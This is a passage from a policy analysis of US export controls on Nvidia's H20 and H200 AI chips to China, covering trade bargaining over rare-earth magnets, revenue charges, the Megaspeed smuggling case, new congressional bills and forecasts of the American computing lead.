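Critics of the July decision relied heavily on this point. They made it most fully in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), signed on July 28 by twenty experts and former officials, including Pottinger and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. The signers called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip". They credited inference with the big gains of the latest reasoning models, which work through a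 problem at length before answering. Buchanan, in the essay that DT Next reprinted, cited a forecast that inference would make up more than 70% of AI computing needs by 2026.

If that is right, officials were judging the H20 by the wrong test. A chip that is poor at training can let Chinese companies serve far more users and run models for longer on each problem. It can also help with the part of training that consists of inference. In his July letter, Moolenaar credited the H20 with directly enabling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

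Some critics overstated the H20's power. Sobolik, in *America Hands China AI Advantage*, calls it Nvidia's most powerful chip for inference, but the H200 has faster memory and more than six times the processing power, and Blackwell chips are better still.

The signatories also argued that every H20 takes memory and manufacturing capacity from chips that American companies want. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, while Blackwell chips had reportedly sold out until late 2025. This is a good argument against making new H20s, but a weak one against selling the stock that Nvidia had already built and could not easily sell elsewhere after the April ban.

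The signatories expected the Chinese military to use the chips, too. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*, a company spokesperson said that H20s "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the administration could see every sale. But the administration could see a sale without knowing how the buyer later used the chip.

The best reply to the critics is that selling China good but older chips still leaves the United States ahead. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, makes this case for the H200. The chip's design dates from 2022, and Nvidia had already replaced it with Blackwell and planned another generation, Rubin, for 2026.

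Older chips also cost more for the same result. The Institute for Progress, which opposed the sales, estimated that Chinese companies using H200s would pay about 50% more than Americans for an equally powerful training system. For inference, they would pay between about the same and five times as much.

That handicap is real, but money can largely overcome it. The think tank expected the Chinese government to subsidise some of the extra cost. Older chips also need more electricity for the same work, but McGuire counts electricity among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. The better a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, the more the number sold matters. The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2025 that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

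### The H200

In early November 2025, Trump said of the most advanced chips, "We will not let anybody have them other than the United States," according to The Washington Times (2025). He can't have meant this literally, since Microsoft announced a licence to send advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates on the same Monday that the paper reported his remarks. But his statement ended the talk of selling China a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, at least for the time being.

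On December 8 Trump approved the H200, which Reuters called Nvidia's "second-most advanced AI chip". Less than five months earlier, Lutnick had assured viewers that China would not get even the third best. Trump had already refused to let China have the B30A, a newer, reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia had planned for that market. But the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, by McGuire's calculation, which makes it better for some inference.

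The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. Officials will consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both limits, as does AMD's MI325X, which is somewhat faster on paper. A B200 with its performance cut in half would also have a TPP below 21,000, but the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

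Sellers have to meet several other conditions:

- The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product since its launch.
- Exports may not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance, though it may test a sample from each batch.
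- The chips may not go to military users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that military users cannot rent access.
- The seller must list the buyer's intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The rule sets a fixed limit, more than four times higher than the 2023 limit. But Kessler defended the change in terms closer to a sliding scale, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release.

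The volume cap is the most useful safeguard because it limits the total number of chips, not just the quality of each one. It also stops growing once Americans stop buying H200s. But the cap is high. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, estimated that it would allow about 890,000 chips, and by May 2026 BIS had approved nearly that many. McGuire estimated that the largest AI data centre of late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, so the allowance would fill three data centres of that size. In March, the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

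Moolenaar's cap of 10% of America's total computing power might not have stopped the sale of 890,000 H200s to China. By McGuire's figures, those chips amount to slightly under 3% of the computing power Nvidia was expected to produce in 2026, and Huawei's output amounts to at most about 4%. The comparison with the cap is rough because these are shares of Nvidia's production for one year. Still, the figures suggest that Moolenaar's limit on the quality of each chip would have mattered more for the H200 than his limit on the total.

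The customer checks are weaker because a laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not who will use it in China. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, Jon Finer, Biden's deputy national security adviser, objected that the government would depend on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the same provisions "significant".

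McGuire warned that Chinese companies could use H200s to build data centres around the world. Officials have partly addressed this by keeping a presumption of denial when a company headquartered in China wants the chips for a site abroad. But McGuire also raised the possibility that a company could use H200s in China and send Huawei chips abroad.

Most of the case for selling the H20 does not apply to the H200. The H20 was poor at training and fell below the 2023 limit, and Huawei already had a chip that could calculate faster. None of this was true of the H200. The H200 was not obsolete in practice either. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips in December 2025 ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. It expected these chips to remain useful for training leading models throughout 2026.

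The argument about dependence still applies to the H200, and is in one way stronger. Chinese developers have little reason to stay with Nvidia unless it offers them something better than Huawei does, and the H200 is better at both training and inference. McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 mainly as a tactic to get a stronger chip, though its later restrictions on the H200 make that explanation less likely. If the aim is only to stay "one step ahead" of Huawei, Washington could have offered a chip slightly better than the 910C, rather than one that Huawei did not expect to match for two years.

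## Chips as a bargaining tool and a source of revenue

In July 2025 Lutnick gave another reason for selling the H20 besides dependence. He said the administration had made the chip part of its trade deal with China over magnets. Car motors, wind turbines and missiles need strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. After Trump announced steep new tariffs in April 2025, Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks some carmakers outside China were halting production.

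### Chips for magnets

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators in June that there would be no trade of chips for rare earths. After the administration reversed its H20 restriction, he called the restriction a negotiating chip that American officials had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the plan may have changed between June and July, or Bessent may have meant only that the written agreement included no such swap. Some advocates of a hard line on China assumed that such a conciliatory move must be a bid for concessions in coming trade talks, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company had yet dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware.

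The exchange argument is hard to reconcile with the dependence argument. If sales keep China dependent, Washington wants China to buy, but in an exchange, the sale is a concession that Washington makes to get something more valuable. Officials could hold both views only if they thought Chinese leaders would make concessions to get chips that would harm China in the long run. Beijing then told its companies not to buy the H20, which suggests that it didn't value the American concession highly. It may have resumed magnet shipments for other reasons, such as the end of American restrictions on chip-design software in early July.

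The trade was still defensible, because American factories needed magnets immediately and new mines and magnet plants take years to build. An official who thought the H20 only moderately useful to China could reasonably have allowed its sale in exchange for a few months' supply of magnets.

A control meant for bargaining needs a different design from one meant to last. A government that plans to trade a control away needs to be able to lift it quickly and with little harm to itself. The other side has to feel the restriction now and believe that it will end in return for something specific. A control meant to last should end only when the danger does, so officials tie it to a published technical limit, close the workarounds and persuade allies to adopt it. Allies will hesitate if they expect Washington to bargain it away. The Dutch government has little reason to give up ASML's sales in China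 for an American policy that Washington may drop in the next round of trade talks.

The government imposed the April restriction on the H20 by notifying Nvidia, which made it easy to reverse and therefore useful for bargaining. But the government justified it by the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, which implied a lasting control. Lifting the restriction in exchange for magnets would not reduce that risk.

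Trading such controls also rewards China for finding things to withhold. In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls. After Trump met Xi, Beijing suspended them for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. China can stop shipping magnets again at any time, but the United States can't take back chips it has sold. The H200 sales came out of the same diplomacy. Trump announced them after his meeting with Xi, and a Reuters story of November 2026 describes the arrangement as a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated.

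### The government's share

In August 2025 Trump added revenue to the reasons for selling. He announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and said he had asked for 20% before Huang bargained him down. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. When Nvidia reported its results at the end of the month, the government had not published a rule for collecting the money.

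There were serious legal doubts about the government taking a share of chip revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge that the government had defended as a user fee, because the amount depended on the value of the cargo. A share of revenue also depends on value. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately prohibits fees for processing or considering a licence application. The government could argue that Nvidia had agreed to pay, but this argument is weak because a company that cannot sell without a licence is in no position to refuse. It could also argue that chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China never leave an American state. Nvidia was the most obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it wanted the licences, which gave it a reason not to.

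The administration chose a safer method for the H200. In January 2026, Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States for an inspection, which the January rule requires. Customs officers collect the tariff there before the chips continue to China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of this detour.

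The president can legally impose a tariff on imports but could not tax exports, and courts have given presidents wide latitude under the 1962 law. The justification is still odd, because officials have to maintain that importing the chips threatens national security but selling them on to China does not. The chips also enter the country only because the government requires it.

The sales would have raised little money for the government. A 15% share of Nvidia's roughly $60 million in licensed H20 revenue would have been about $9 million, and it is unclear whether the company ever paid it. The tariff on the $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, would have been about $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price. If Chinese companies had bought all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by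 May, at $25,000 each, the tariff would have raised $5.5 billion, about a tenth of one percent of a year's federal revenue.

Critics in both parties objected more to the idea of charging for export licences than to the amount. Krishnamoorthi said that putting a price on security would signal to China and America's allies that American principles were negotiable for a fee. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to grant licences. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger the H20 poses, and if the chip is harmless, Nvidia should be free to sell it without paying.

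Trump argued that the H20 was obsolete, so the country gave up nothing and gained 15% of the sales revenue. Bessent suggested that the arrangement could be a model for other industries. The Cipher Brief describes another rationale, that controlled access preserves some leverage that outright denial would not. It also reports critics' concern that American companies could finance the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

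Another possible defence of the charge is the one economists give for pollution taxes. Some sales may do a little harm without being bad enough to ban, and a charge makes the seller take that harm into account. But such a charge would rise with the chip's power and the risk posed by the buyer, whereas the H200 tariff is the same for Tencent as for a company with no reported links to the Chinese military.

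The charge also works against the aim of taking customers from Huawei. If Nvidia passes it on to buyers, American chips become more expensive relative to Huawei's. Nvidia could instead absorb it out of its large profit margins. Chinese buyers would then hardly notice, but the government would still earn more from every licence it granted.

### The Megaspeed case

The U.S. government collects no tariff on smuggled chips and gains no concessions from Beijing for them. Smuggled chips still keep Chinese developers working with CUDA, and they may help explain why China could be selective about licensed H200s.

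The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore. In the Associated Press story *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, Catalini and Rugaber put its reported purchases of advanced Nvidia chips at more than $4 billion. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" that it had exported chips to China illicitly. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Both figures come from press reports, and the Justice Department was still investigating in mid-November 2026.

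By then the case had divided Trump's cabinet. On November 13 Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen." The list is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to companies on it.

Two days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, citing unnamed sources, that Bessent had asked Lutnick at a White House meeting on November 5 why Megaspeed was not on the list, and that Lutnick had promised to look into it. A Commerce Department spokesperson called this false and said no such conversation had taken place. Bessent refused to discuss it. The evidence for the long disagreement between departments is therefore Bessent's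 public statement, but the confrontation itself remains in dispute.

Accounts of Nvidia's part in the delay conflict. The New York Times reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation denied to the Associated Press that Nvidia had intervened.

Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Lutnick made a similar argument to senior White House officials against export restrictions in general. The Commerce Department had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year, according to Axios's review of official notices. If the sources are right, bargaining with Beijing had weakened export controls well beyond those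 on the H20. A department that wants to keep relations calm for the sake of trade has a reason to hold back even against suspected smugglers, whom nobody in the administration defends.

Smuggling is hard to measure, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). A modern AI chip uses perhaps 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so this would be very roughly 750,000 to a million chips. That is about as many as BIS had approved for legal sale, and many times more than Nvidia sold under licence.

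In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, after resigning as Nvidia's chief executive the month before and then returning to the job, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. These statements describe what he and the company believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips.

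### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips without breaking American law by renting remote access to them in data centres outside China. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, argues that the large Malaysian data centres serving Chinese AI companies resulted mostly from a system that the US government had chosen for good reasons.

According to the New York Times report that Rogelberg cites, Trump officials approached the American company Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion contract to lease chips to Tencent. Kessler told colleagues that Lutnick was concerned because cancelling it would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The lease involved about as many chips as Nvidia sold to China under license in the quarter to October.

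On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote and directed the rule, and calls it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

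The rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Officials who mainly wanted to protect a trade truce would probably have waited. The rule looks more like a control meant to last than something new to trade, because it closes a workaround and covers several countries, though its timing would also suit officials who wanted to bargain with it.

A week later, on November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies and organisations on the Entity List. To make this administrative decision, officials need reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, which is a much lower standard than proof of a crime.

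### The defence bill

Meanwhile, Congress was trying to put stricter controls into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The measures still needed the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signalled it on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

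Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out what the three bills would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
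- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bills. As of December 4, they had not released the final text, which Congress still had to pass and Trump still had to sign.

Trump already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would change little at first. Its main effect would be to stop Trump and Lutnick from offering Blackwell in exchange for magnets or anything else for 18 months, which is short for a control meant to last. The ban could end in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be at least a generation old and officials will be able to call it an older chip, as they did the H200. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review, subject to the 30-day window.

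Scott gave his support shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. He said in his opening statement that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, asked how Huang could now support such limits when Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The committee wants to question Lutnick on December 17 and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*.

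Nvidia was still not selling licensed H200s to China on December 4, Faisal reports. When the company announced the halt in November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain it or say whether it was permanent. Huang's return does not seem to have ended the halt so far, though he told the senators that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

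### Two forecasts of the American lead

On December 2, Rhodium Group published estimates of how two policies would affect the American lead in computing power. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American computing power but steers the business through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. In both scenarios, the outcome in 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

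| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These numbers allow a rough test of the dependence argument, which holds that access to American chips keeps Chinese production growing slowly while strict controls make it grow quickly. If that is entirely right, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would still give it a much larger lead in 2027. The transactional policy would have an advantage after 2030, because China would have a weaker chip industry and Washington could cut off much of the computing power that Chinese companies relied on.

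The value of the early lead depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so a few years of extra computing power might matter enormously. Huang and others expect it to be another step in normal development and consider Chinese companies' long-term dependence on American chips more valuable.

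Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely follow a muddled course between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either. Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance. If Beijing does so regardless of what Washington decides, strict enforcement produces the larger American lead in 2030, whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly.
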